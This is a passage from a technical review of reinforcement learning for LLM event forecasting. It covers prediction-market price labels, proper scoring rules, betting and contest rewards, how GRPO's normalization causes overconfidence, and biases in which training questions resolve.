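They also describe a method from Danny Halawi and colleagues, which accepts forecasts within 15 points of the price in the direction of the outcome. If the price is 60% and the event happens, forecasts from 60% to 75% count as correct. For the political contract, this rule would accept a forecast of 72% as often as one of 83%, so it would show the direction of the bias but not its size. Even if the 70% price were exactly right, the rule would accept forecasts just above it more often than those just below, because the event would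 happen 70% of the time.

Another option is to use a later price as the label, after some of the uncertainty has gone. This helps with questions that have no clear resolution, but political prices on Kalshi remain compressed even in the last hour of trading.

### Experiments with price labels

Amit Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how noisy labels affect training, using school mathematics problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. One version rewarded a small model for getting close to the answer. Another treated the answer as a percentage chance, drew a random yes or no with that probability, and rewarded the model for getting close to the result. After 512 examples, the model gave the right answer about 75% of the time with the exact labels and 65% with the random ones. At this scale, training on random labels worked less well than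 rewarding only the format of the answers, which reached about 67.5%.

Levy then trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on the prices of the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions. Their average log loss, measured against the prices, fell from 0.98–1.66 to 0.31–0.42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model without this training, scored 0.62. The small models learned to predict Polymarket prices, but these results don't show that they predicted events better, because a model gets full credit for reproducing a biased price.

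When Levy trained models on outcomes, they ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy attributed this to noise, but the two experiments also used different questions and different sources of information. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets a scaling step in the reward that can distort probabilities and says it weakens the outcome-based results. The failure is therefore poor evidence against outcome training, which has worked in larger experiments.

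In 2026, one developer described switching from training on Polymarket prices to training on real outcomes. Training on prices was stable and quickly improved forecasts on heavily traded questions, but the gains carried over poorly to other kinds of question. The developer's explanation is that heavily traded questions attract a lot of online commentary, so the model learns to find someone else's forecast instead of working out its own, which is of little use when nobody has written about the question.

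This explanation is plausible, and the problem it describes would exist even if every price were correct. But the developer switched to outcomes after giving the model much better search tools, so the later improvement can't be credited to the labels alone.

### Prices in the news and in pretraining text

Market prices can reach a model even when they are not its labels, because news articles quote them, and so do the summaries that many developers prepare for each question. In a note on 1,024 such summaries, Levy found that one contained the exact Polymarket price at the time of the forecast, seven contained figures close to it, and ten contained outdated prices that differed substantially. The eight exact or close cases make up 0.8% of the total. Levy calculates that those in the main experiment could change the gap between two models' log losses by at most 0.039, compared with actual gaps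 of 0.2 to 0.3.

Such a count misses indirect influence. An article can convey what market prices imply by calling a candidate the clear favorite, without giving a number.

When the training labels are market prices, a model that sees the price can earn a high reward by copying it. With outcomes as labels, the model earns more by correcting the price, if training includes enough examples to show how. Hiding prices during training would force the model to work out its own forecast, but would give it less chance to learn how prices go wrong.

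Pretraining text is harder to control. It includes racing odds, election odds and people's guesses about rare events, and a model could learn from all of these to overstate small chances before outcome training begins. We don't yet know how much of the bias models absorb this way.

### Betting profit

Betting profit depends on outcomes too, and developers already use it to test forecasters. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on outcomes and estimated that its bets on Polymarket would have returned more than 10%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) calculates the average return from betting $1 in every market on the side that the forecast favors.

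Rewarding the model with the profit from a fixed-size bet would teach it very little about probabilities. If it buys one Yes contract whenever its forecast q is above the price m, its expected profit on each purchase is p − m, where p is the true chance, regardless of how far q is above m. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 90% forecast when the price is 50% and the true chance is 60%. The forecast is much less accurate than the price, but the bet gains 10 cents on average, as it would with a forecast of 51% or 60%. If the price were 50 cents on every question, this reward would be equivalent to rewarding correct yes/no answers, which doesn't penalize overconfidence.

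Variation among a model's answers would make the problem worse. If its answers to this question vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 16% of them fall below the price and lead to the wrong bet, so the average profit is 6.8 cents. If the answers vary around 80% instead, almost none fall below the price and the average profit is close to 10 cents, so the model earns more reward by exaggerating.

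Larger bets on larger disagreements don't solve this. Gu and colleagues derive a betting rule from each proper score and prove that it makes an expected profit whenever the forecast scores better than the price, provided that trading costs are small. For the Brier score, the rule is to buy 2 · (q − m) contracts, and the expected profit is

2 · (q − m) · (p − m) = [(m − p)² − (q − p)²] + (q − m)²

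The part in square brackets is the forecast's advantage over the price in expected Brier score. The last term grows with the distance between the forecast and the price, whether or not the forecast is accurate. This makes the rule sensible for someone who already has a good forecast but unsuitable as a training reward, as the same example shows:

| Forecast | One contract | 2 · (q − m) contracts at 50 cents | Same purchase from a market maker |
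|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 10 cents | 0.2 cents | 0.19 cents |
| 60% | 10 cents | 2 cents | 1 cent |
| 90% | 10 cents | 8 cents | −8 cents |

The market maker in the last column is an automated program that raises its price as a trader buys. Moving the price from 50% to 90% costs an average of 70 cents per contract, which is too much for a contract with a 60% chance of paying out. The price increase exactly cancels the last term of the formula, so profit equals the improvement in the score and the true chance is the best forecast. On an exchange where a small trader barely moves the price, exaggerating the forecast is more profitable on average than giving the true chance.

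Gu and colleagues also show that a forecaster can profit despite being less accurate than the prices it bets against. They simulated bets on Kalshi and Polymarket using 94,453 forecasts from 18 AI models. With one of its prompts, GPT-5.5 lost 15.4% of the money spent because it was less accurate than the market, but gained 32.2% from disagreeing with the market. Its total return was 16.8%, with an interval from 2.3% to 33.3%. The simulation assumes that bets don't move prices, so real returns could be lower.

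A model trained on profit could still learn about the favorite-longshot bias. If favorites are underpriced, the model earns money by stating probabilities above their prices. It would learn from the reward which way to correct the price, but not by how much.

### Rank in a contest

Many forecasting contests score entries with a proper rule and then reward only the top few. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate toward 0% or 100%. This exaggeration makes a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident.

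*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows why a forecaster can gain by exaggerating when only the best score wins. In its example, one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance and another thinks 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks is 20% likely. By reporting 95% instead, the first forecaster wins whenever the event happens, and so expects to win 80% of the time. The exaggeration worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0225, but the score matters only for deciding the winner.

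Contestants do use such strategies. The winner of a 2017 college basketball contest on the data science site Kaggle modeled both the games and the other entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which better scores give a higher chance of winning.

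A forecaster who exaggerates is less likely to outscore an accurate one when there are more questions. Suppose events are independent and each has an 80% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 80% and another always says 95%. Over ten events, the exaggerator gets the better Brier score if at least nine happen, which has about a 38% chance. Over 100 events, at least 88 must happen, which has about a 2.5% chance.

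GRPO compares several answers to the same question by subtracting the group's average score from each answer's score. It differs from a contest of this kind because the size of the difference matters, not just the order. Witkowski and colleagues use a similar method, from a 2004 paper by Kilgour and Gerchak, because honesty remains the best strategy when the average of other people's scores is subtracted. Rank can still influence a model if developers train many versions and keep the one that scores highest on a short test. Some of the winners will then be versions that exaggerated and got lucky.

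### Small probabilities

A reward can have the right optimum and still do little to correct a particular error. The Brier score depends only on the difference between the forecast and the true chance, so stating 3% for a 1% event costs as much as stating 52% for a 50% event. The log score and a bettor's loss treat the two errors very differently:

| Forecast or price | True chance | Added Brier loss | Added log loss | Average loss for a buyer at that price |
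|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 50% | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 4% |
| 5% | 3% | 0.0004 | 0.0049 | 40% |
| 3% | 1% | 0.0004 | 0.0092 | 67% |

The log loss is about 11 times as large for the 1% event as for the 50% event, and the buyer's percentage loss is about 17 times as large. Brier training therefore penalizes a favorite-longshot bias much less than log training does.

The difference also affects individual training updates. Suppose a model gives two answers, 1% and 3%, to a question about an event with a 1% chance of happening. Ninety-nine times out of 100 the event doesn't happen, and the 1% answer's Brier score is better by 0.0008. If the model answers 40% and 60% to another question, the better answer's Brier score is better by 0.20, which is 250 times as much. With the log score, the gaps are 0.02 and 0.41, a ratio of only 20. So when updates are proportional to score differences, questions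 near 50% dominate Brier training much more than log training.

The unlikely event happens once in 100 times, and the 3% answer then has the better Brier score by 0.039. The 1% answer does slightly better the other 99 times, by a total of 0.079, so it scores better overall. But a run with few such questions may contain no yes outcomes, or more than 1 in 100.

Developers can choose a score that puts more weight on small probabilities. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions with five proper scores. One of these, Beta(2,8), emphasizes low probabilities, but its weight peaks at 12.5% and falls to zero at 0%. Its formula penalizes stating 3% for a 1% event about six times as much as stating 52% for a 50% event, compared with eleven times as much under the log score.

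On 965 test questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.110 before training to 0.043 after log training, 0.045 after Beta(2,8) training and 0.057 after Brier training. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training three times each. The average ECE was 0.043 for log and 0.066 for Brier, but the worst log run (0.063) had a higher error than the best Brier run (0.059), so the log score's advantage is likely but not certain. ECE also averages over all probabilities, so these results don't show whether the improvement came from the small ones.

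Turtel and colleagues treat any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1% to keep the log score from giving unlimited penalties. The score therefore doesn't reward the model for distinguishing a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million. No scoring rule can correct errors about unlikely events if the training questions include none.

### Scores and wealth

The log score has an exact counterpart in betting. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study bettors who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, a strategy known as Kelly betting. At price m, a bettor who believes the chance is q ends up with

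- q / m times the original wealth if the event happens
- (1 − q) / (1 − m) times the original wealth if it does not.

The logarithm of this multiple equals the bettor's log score minus the market's. Unlike profit from a fixed bet, profit measured this way is a proper reward, which means a forecaster maximizes its expected reward by reporting the true chance.

Suppose two such bettors start with equal wealth, and one correctly puts the chance of each event at 1% while the other puts it at 3%. The market price is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, here 2%. If the event doesn't happen, the correct bettor gains 1% and the other loses 1%. If it does, the correct bettor loses half their wealth and the other gains half. The logarithm of the ratio of the correct bettor's wealth to the other's rises by an average of 0.0092 per event, the same as the added log loss in the table.

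After 500 such events, the correct bettor would typically be about 100 times as rich as the other, although luck makes the result vary widely. The price would then be close to 1%. If the disagreement were between 50% and 52%, the correct bettor would typically be only about 1.5 times as rich. This market corrects errors in small probabilities much faster than errors of the same size near 50%.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that the market's total log loss exceeds that of its best bettor by at most ln(1 / w), where w is that bettor's initial share of the wealth. With 100 equally rich bettors, the limit is 4.6, no matter how many events they bet on.

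Real markets have stayed biased because they don't meet these conditions. The proof assumes that the same bettors keep reinvesting their wealth, so those who overrate longshots lose their influence. In practice, new customers bring new money, and many people bet only a small share of their wealth. Bettors who stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount also bet as if their beliefs were closer to the price, which slows the transfer of wealth.

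A model in training has no wealth to lose, so overstating small chances doesn't reduce its influence over the next forecast. Only updates to its parameters can reduce the error. The log score's average penalty for that error matches the rate at which a Kelly bettor with the same beliefs would fall behind. The Brier score's average penalty for an error of the same size in percentage points is no larger for a 1% event than for a coin toss.

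## How the learning algorithm can distort probabilities

A proper score determines which forecast earns the highest average reward, but training may not produce that forecast. The model changes through thousands of small updates, each based on a few sampled answers and one outcome per question. A common update rule pushes the model toward a different forecast, and even with a sound rule, noise can keep the model from getting close to the right forecast.

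### From scores to updates

A language model can give different forecasts for the same question, such as 60% one time and 70% the next, and each answer has some probability. A policy gradient method adjusts these probabilities. For each sampled answer, it finds the change in the model's parameters that would make the answer more likely, and multiplies that change by the answer's advantage. The advantage is the answer's reward minus a baseline, which estimates the reward the model usually gets on that question. A negative advantage makes the answer less likely.

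If the baseline doesn't depend on the answer, the average update points in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Under a proper scoring rule, that direction leads toward the true probability.

Algorithms differ in how they estimate the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict the reward. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses the average reward of the other answers to the same question. GRPO uses the average of the whole group, including the answer itself, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

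advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Including the answer in its own baseline makes the average update slightly smaller but doesn't change its direction. The division has a larger effect. It mainly changes how much weight each problem gets in mathematics, where a problem has one right answer, but a forecasting question can resolve either way, and the division gives the two outcomes different weights.

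### Why the division makes forecasts too extreme

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive the effect for yes/no questions. Let p be the true chance, and let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the scores of a forecast q if the event happens and if it does not. Across the model's answers, the scores have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ if the event happens, and mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ if it does not. Without the division, the average advantage of q is proportional to

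p · (S(q, 1) − μ₁) + (1 − p) · (S(q, 0) − μ₀)

This is the expected score of q minus a constant, so it is highest when q = p. With the division and a large group, it is approximately

(p / σ₁) · (S(q, 1) − μ₁) + ((1 − p) / σ₀) · (S(q, 0) − μ₀)

The model therefore trains as if the true chance were

p* = (p / σ₁) / (p / σ₁ + (1 − p) / σ₀)

Dividing by the spread of scores gives extra weight to the outcome with the smaller spread. When a model's forecasts are above 50%, their scores vary less if the event happens, so the division trains the model to overstate the chance that it will.

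For example, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model answers 60%, 70% and 80% equally often. The standard deviation of its log scores is 0.118 if the event happens and 0.284 if it does not.

| Forecast | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it does not | Average | Average with the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.147 | +0.327 | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 70% | +0.007 | +0.039 | +0.017 | +0.08 |
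| 80% | +0.140 | −0.366 | −0.012 | +0.45 |

Without the division, training favors the correct answer of 70%. With it, training favors 80%, and the formula gives p* = 85%.

The target then moves as the model does. If the model's answers lie close together around q, the ratio of σ₀ to σ₁ is q / (1 − q) for any smooth proper score. Substituting this into the formula gives

logit(p*) = logit(p) + logit(q)

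If the true chance is 70% and the forecasts are near 70%, the target is 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target is 93%, then 97%. Whenever the true chance is above 50%, the target is higher than the current forecast, so the forecasts keep rising until they reach the highest probability the model can state. They keep falling if the true chance is below 50%.

Bereket and Leskovec found a similar distortion in simulations with the Brier score and suspected that it affects proper scores in general. The ratio above supports this, at least for models whose answers are close together. For questions with more than two possible outcomes, *AlphaBet* derives a version of the formula in which the division can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

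### Two experiments on overconfidence

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the algorithms on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true chance, drawn at random between 0% and 100%. The model was a simple table that learned how often to state each probability from 1% to 99% for each category. Its reward was the log score.

With standard GRPO, the trained model predicted 1% for every category with a true chance below 50% and 99% for every category above it. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239, about what these forecasts should produce, because the less likely outcome has a 25% chance on average and the model gave it 1%. Without the division, the ECE was 0.002. It was also 0.002 with RLOO, and 0.005 with PPO.

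The second experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and data from a laboratory screen in which biologists reduced the activity of individual genes. The model estimated the chance that reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene expression. Bereket and Leskovec tested it on genes that were not in the training data.

| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | ECE, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
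|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy here is the share of questions on which the forecast was on the correct side of 50%. It is almost the same for all four algorithms, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

The figure of 0.292 comes from late in training. The GRPO model's score on validation data had started to fall much earlier, but Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see what forecasts the model would settle on. A developer who stopped training when the score began to fall would probably have got a less overconfident model.

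This error is the opposite of the favorite-longshot bias. The division pushes an accurate forecast of 3% down toward 0.1%, whereas the bias would raise it toward 5%. A model that forecasts 99% when the true chance is 70%, and 1% when it is 30%, has a recalibration slope of 0.18, while compressed prices have a slope above 1. If a model's forecasts start out compressed, training with the division could make them look well calibrated for a while, as they pass through the correct values before becoming too extreme.

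### The same error in event forecasting

The gene data had equal numbers of yes and no answers and covered a narrow subject, so they don't show how large the error is for news events. *AlphaBet* tested this directly by training GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search for news and forecast Polymarket events. It trained the model once with the division and once without it, then repeated the comparison with log rewards instead of Brier rewards. The Brier scores below range from 0 to 2.

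| Reward | Brier score with the division | Brier score without it | Unusable answers with the division | Unusable answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 of 3,188 | 3 of 3,188 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 of 3,188 | 13 of 3,188 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse. With Brier rewards, roughly half of the gap comes from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score. With log rewards, the numbers of unusable answers are similar, so nearly all of the gap comes from the probabilities. The division mostly harmed calibration, and the forecasts were too extreme. As in the gene experiment, there was no significant difference in how often the model's top choice was correct.

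Turtel and colleagues had already removed the division for this reason in their 2025 Polymarket study. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 yes/no questions. For each question, they picked a random date when the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the Brier score. The model saw each question only once, in chronological order, because repeating questions led to severe overfitting.

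With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, 7.9% were. Most Kalshi prices are that extreme too, so a good forecaster of such markets would often give extreme probabilities. The shares alone therefore don't prove that the first model was overconfident, and 7.9% may be too low. Many of the first model's forecasts were exactly 0 or 1, which is clearer evidence of overconfidence. For example, it gave a probability of 0.000 that President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, which was unlikely but not impossible.

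Removing the division made some answers switch between English and Chinese or break down into fragments. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish, text in the wrong language and missing explanations, and expanded the training data with 100,000 questions generated by a language model. After these changes, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme, and gibberish was less common but still occurred.

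They also tried ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline and doesn't divide. They compared the trained models with OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, and with Polymarket prices from the same moment on 1,265 later questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
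| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax's Brier score was significantly better than o1's, but the score for GRPO without the division was not. Both were clearly worse than the market's. The market was better mainly at telling which events would happen, and poor calibration explains little of the gap. If the ReMax forecasts were off by 6.2 percentage points everywhere, correcting them would improve the Brier score by only 0.004, while the market's lead over ReMax is 0.039.

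### Group size

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers per question, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Suppose a model answers 70% and 80% for an event with a 60% chance. The 80% answer scores better whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time, and its gain in those cases is the same size as its loss in the others. Training therefore favors 80%, although 70% is closer to the true chance. A contest that rewards only the best score creates the same incentive to exaggerate.

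Larger groups don't reliably solve the problem. The same paper calculated the division's effect for a reward that includes a bonus for varied answers. The division changed the mix of answers that training settles on by 0.19 with groups of four and by 0.08 with groups of eight, but the effect did not shrink steadily as groups grew. That reward isn't a forecasting score, so the figures don't carry over directly. For forecasting scores, the formula for p* describes very large groups, and it still gives extreme forecasts.

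Without the division, group size matters much less. For a group of G answers, the average update keeps the same direction but is (G − 1) / G times its full size, which is 75% for groups of four and 94% for the groups of 16 in *AlphaBet*. More answers also give a better estimate of the baseline, but only more questions can provide more information about events, because one outcome determines the scores of the whole group.

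The answers in a small group may also all get the same reward, in which case none has an advantage over the others and the model learns nothing. In the article published by Thinking Machines, Mantic reports that this rarely happens with Brier rewards, because different probabilities get different scores. Groups of eight were therefore large enough.

### Noise from single outcomes

Mantic also trained without the division. It suggests that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score because Brier rewards are bounded, which makes the updates less variable.

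A surprising outcome shows how this could happen. Suppose the model answers 1% and 5%, and the event happens. The table compares the gap between those answers' scores with the gap for answers of 40% and 60% to an ordinary question:

| Score | Gap on the surprising question | Gap on the ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1.61 | 0.41 |
| Brier | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The surprise has four times as much influence as the ordinary question under the log score, but less than half as much under the Brier score. The drawback of the log score's greater sensitivity to small probabilities is that a few surprises can dominate a batch of questions. Even so, Turtel and colleagues trained successfully with log rewards in their comparison of scoring rules.

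Mantic's training raised the model's score on Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. That put it slightly ahead of the best general models tested. The gain was only about 3 points when the model had no research summaries and no tools for building a probability distribution. These are log scores, which combine calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better calibration.

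In some settings, a single outcome seems too noisy even for the Brier score. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. When they scored the forecast for each play against the final result, calibration got worse. They say this happened because one game's result is a noisy sign of a team's chances at any point, and because the updates damaged the model's written reasoning until it no longer made sense.

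They fixed the first fault by replacing each game's result with a win rate, the share of past games that teams in a similar situation won. For a 60% chance, the standard deviation is 49 percentage points for a single result and 2.5 points for a win rate from 400 independent games. They addressed the second fault by having the model answer without reasoning, or by excluding the reasoning text from the training updates. When it answered without reasoning, the trained model was as well calibrated as the betting market.

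Training on a win rate should also make GRPO's division much less harmful, because each question then has one fixed target instead of two outcomes that the division could weight differently.

But training on a win rate limits what the model can learn, because two teams in the same recorded situation get the same target even if one has just lost its quarterback. The trained model's Brier score matched that of a simple table of past results, and Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining advantage to live information that neither the model nor the table had. The method also needs many similar past cases, which exist for football but not for most political events. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out that even where such cases exist, estimates from a finite number of them still contain noise.

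Outcome rewards have worked in the larger studies of news events, so the football result doesn't show that single outcomes are always inadequate. All the plays in a game share one final result, so thousands of plays contain far less independent information than thousands of separate questions.

Training on the same outcome several times can still help. *AlphaBet* trained on 1,028 events averaging almost four forecast dates each. Its Brier score was 0.626, compared with 0.668 when it used one date per event and the same number of answers in each training step. The improvement was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed.

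### Probability floors

The effect of the floor that keeps log penalties finite depends on what the floor applies to.

In the scoring-rule comparison by Turtel and colleagues, the limit applies to the forecast itself, so the true chance is still the best answer when it is between 0.1% and 99.9%.

In its log-reward test, *AlphaBet* instead applied a floor of 0.1% only to the probability of the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 0% then gets a perfect score if the event doesn't happen and the same limited penalty as a forecast of 0.1% if it does. *AlphaBet* proves that this score is not proper, using events with a chance below the floor, but the problem extends to events with a chance of up to about 0.27%. For an event with a 0.2% chance, the expected score is −0.0138 for a forecast of 0% and −0.0144 for a forecast of 0.2%, so the false forecast scores better. The main *AlphaBet* runs avoid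 this because they use the Brier score, which needs no floor.

Limits on the answers a model may give have the opposite effect. Bereket and Leskovec's models could not go below 1%, so they overstated the chance of any rarer event. BLF, a forecasting system that *AlphaBet* used for comparison, limits yes/no forecasts to between 5% and 95%, so a 1% event gets a forecast of 5% and a 99% event gets 95%. This creates a favorite-longshot bias at the ends of the scale, although nobody misjudged the events. Kalshi's minimum price of 1 cent can have the same effect on very unlikely contracts.

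### Questions without a list of answers

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenForecaster, a model based on Qwen3-8B and trained on questions such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. A yes/no forecaster only has to choose a probability, but OpenForecaster must also think of an answer. It gives one answer and the probability q that it is right, and a second model checks the answer. The Brier-style score is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, so a forecast of 0% always scores zero.

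They compared three rewards, all with GRPO and without the division:

- **Accuracy alone.** The stated probability had no effect on the reward, so nothing kept it honest. The model's average Brier-style score was below zero, worse than if it had always stated 0%.
- **Brier alone.** Calibration improved, but the model answered "Unknown" with a probability near zero in about 40% of samples.
- **Accuracy plus Brier.** The model answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples. It was more accurate than with the Brier reward alone, and its Brier-style score was as good.

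The Brier reward encourages "Unknown" because it gives very little reward for a good guess on a hard question. If the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right and it says so, its expected reward is 0.05² = 0.0025, barely more than the zero it gets for "Unknown". Noise easily hides such a small difference, so the model stops exploring possible answers. Adding a point for a correct answer raises the expected reward to 0.0525. The extra point doesn't directly affect calibration, because it doesn't depend on the probability the model states, so 5% is still the best probability to state.

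Chandak and colleagues used the combined reward for open-ended questions and the Brier score alone for yes/no questions, where the model doesn't have to come up with an answer. Training also improved calibration on general knowledge and science tests unrelated to forecasting.

### What remains after the repairs

Removing the division eliminates a systematic push toward 0% and 100%, but it doesn't guarantee good calibration. In the scoring-rule comparison by Turtel and colleagues, every run omitted the division and used a proper reward, but the model trained with a score called Beta(8,8) still had an ECE of 0.095, close to the untrained model's 0.110. Beta(8,8) penalizes a small error near 10% less than a thousandth as much as the same error near 50%. When the true chance is 10%, a forecast of 10% still earns the highest expected reward, but the gain from correcting a small error is too small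 to have much effect in 200 training steps.

The log-trained model did much better, with an ECE of 0.043, but its remaining calibration error doesn't look like random variation between answers. Taking the median of five answers to each question improved its Brier score from 0.165 to 0.163 but did not lower its ECE, which was 0.047. If the answers had been wrong in different directions, the median should have reduced the calibration error too.

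Other parts of the training process can also preserve or add errors. Many developers penalize a model for moving too far from its original version, which stabilizes training but preserves some of the original model's mistakes. If the original model overstates small chances, the trained one will too, to a lesser degree. Turtel and colleagues left this penalty out of their scoring-rule comparison because it sacrifices forecast quality to keep the model similar to the original. Mantic describes a technical error that arises because developers often use one program to generate answers and another to calculate updates. The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same text, which biases the updates. Mantic reduced the problem with integrated software and a correction to the advantages.

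A lower ECE also doesn't mean that training has fixed errors at both ends of the scale. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the improvement in Brier score into three parts: less bias (systematic over- or underestimation), better information and less noise. Reduced bias accounted for about 60% of the estimated improvement in both the log-trained and the Brier-trained model. Only 27% of the training questions resolved yes, and forecasts shifted toward lower probabilities after training. Much of the effect of training may therefore have been to lower forecasts in general, which corrects the intercept in the recalibration equation but not necessarily the slope.

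## Which questions resolve, and when

A model trained with a proper score and a sound update rule learns how often events happened among its training questions. Its forecasts will still be wrong if those questions resolved yes more or less often than similar questions usually do.

### Early resolution

Suppose 1,000 questions each ask whether an event will happen within a year. Each event has a 20% chance, and the risk is constant through the year. The chance that an event has not happened by the middle of the year is √0.8, or 89.4%, so after six months about 106 questions have resolved yes. None has resolved no, because the other events could still happen in the remaining six months. If a developer trains a model on the resolved questions at that point, the model gets the best possible score by forecasting 100% on every question.

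Real training sets also contain questions whose deadlines have passed. Adding 1,000 similar questions from a year earlier, of which 200 resolved yes and 800 no, brings the total to 306 yes answers out of 1,106. A model that can't distinguish the two batches learns to forecast 28%, while a model given the deadlines could learn that questions with late deadlines always resolve yes.

Collecting questions over many years removes this bias only if the number of new questions is stable. If that number doubles every year, about 27% of the questions that resolve in any month resolve yes, because the early yes answers come from newer and larger batches than the no answers.

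The bias can also favor no. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question had resolved by 2025, the answer had to be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early, and that at least 10% of those in another dataset were trivial for the same reason.

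Their remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the evaluation. In the first example, that would exclude all 106 early answers. In their 2025 Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues did this by limiting their test set to questions originally scheduled to close before they built the dataset. They list this as an extra step for the test set and describe no such step for the 10,000 training questions. Their model may therefore have learned to predict yes too often on questions that can resolve early.

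The random forecast dates in that study also risked leaking answers, because they could fall anywhere up to a market's scheduled close. If an event happened three months into a one-year question, three-quarters of its forecast dates would come after the event, and the news headlines in the prompt could contain the answer. For the test set, the researchers had another model look for such leaks and removed the affected questions.

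Other training sets are exposed to different degrees:

- *FutureWorld* asks about the next day, which leaves almost no time for early resolution.
- In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues use horizons of days to several weeks. The last training forecast is from January 2025, a year before the paper appeared, so the deadlines had probably passed.
- In the Thinking Machines article, Mantic's questions all ask whether an event will occur before a certain date, which is the form most prone to this bias. The article doesn't mention a check that every deadline had passed.
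- *Forecast-Dojo* keeps training events that opened and closed within a nine-month window. If the recorded close is the day the market actually ended, a one-year question could enter only by resolving early.

Excluding every question with a future deadline is safe but discards the information in questions that are still open. In the first example, the 1,000 questions were open for a combined 473 years during the six months. Dividing 106 events by 473 years gives a rate of 0.22 per year, which implies a 20% chance over a full year. Mantic's model could learn this way because it first estimates when an event is likely to happen and derives the yes/no probability from that, but its reward uses only the final answer.

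### Selection that depends on the outcome

Early resolution is one case of a more general problem. Let s₁ be the chance that a question enters the training set if its answer is yes, and s₀ the chance if its answer is no. The best forecast on the training set is then

logit(learned probability) = logit(true probability) + ln(s₁ / s₀)

If the ratio s₁ / s₀ is the same for every question, selection shifts all forecasts up or down on the logit scale and leaves the recalibration slope at 1. If the ratio depends on how likely the event was, selection can also change the slope.

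*Forecast-Dojo* uses a filter that could bias a model's training data. To avoid trivial questions, it removes events whose actual outcome had a typical market price above about 95 cents. Suppose 1,000 contracts trade steadily at 3 cents and that price is accurate. The filter removes the 970 that resolve no, because "no" was priced at 97 cents, and keeps the 30 that resolve yes. A model trained on those 30 would learn that 3-cent contracts always resolve yes.

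This filter raises the lowest probabilities and lowers the highest, as the favorite-longshot bias does. Another filter probably has the opposite effect. For events with several possible outcomes, it requires regular trading in the contract that eventually won. Longshots tend to trade less, so this filter is more likely to remove events that a longshot won.

The trading filter removed 7,086 of 9,051 training events. The first filter, together with a check for flat prices, removed another 188. These counts don't measure the filters' net effect on the probabilities a model would learn. Both filters would be safer if they used the leading contract instead of the winning one, because the leader is known before the event resolves.

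### Yes-rates differ between sources

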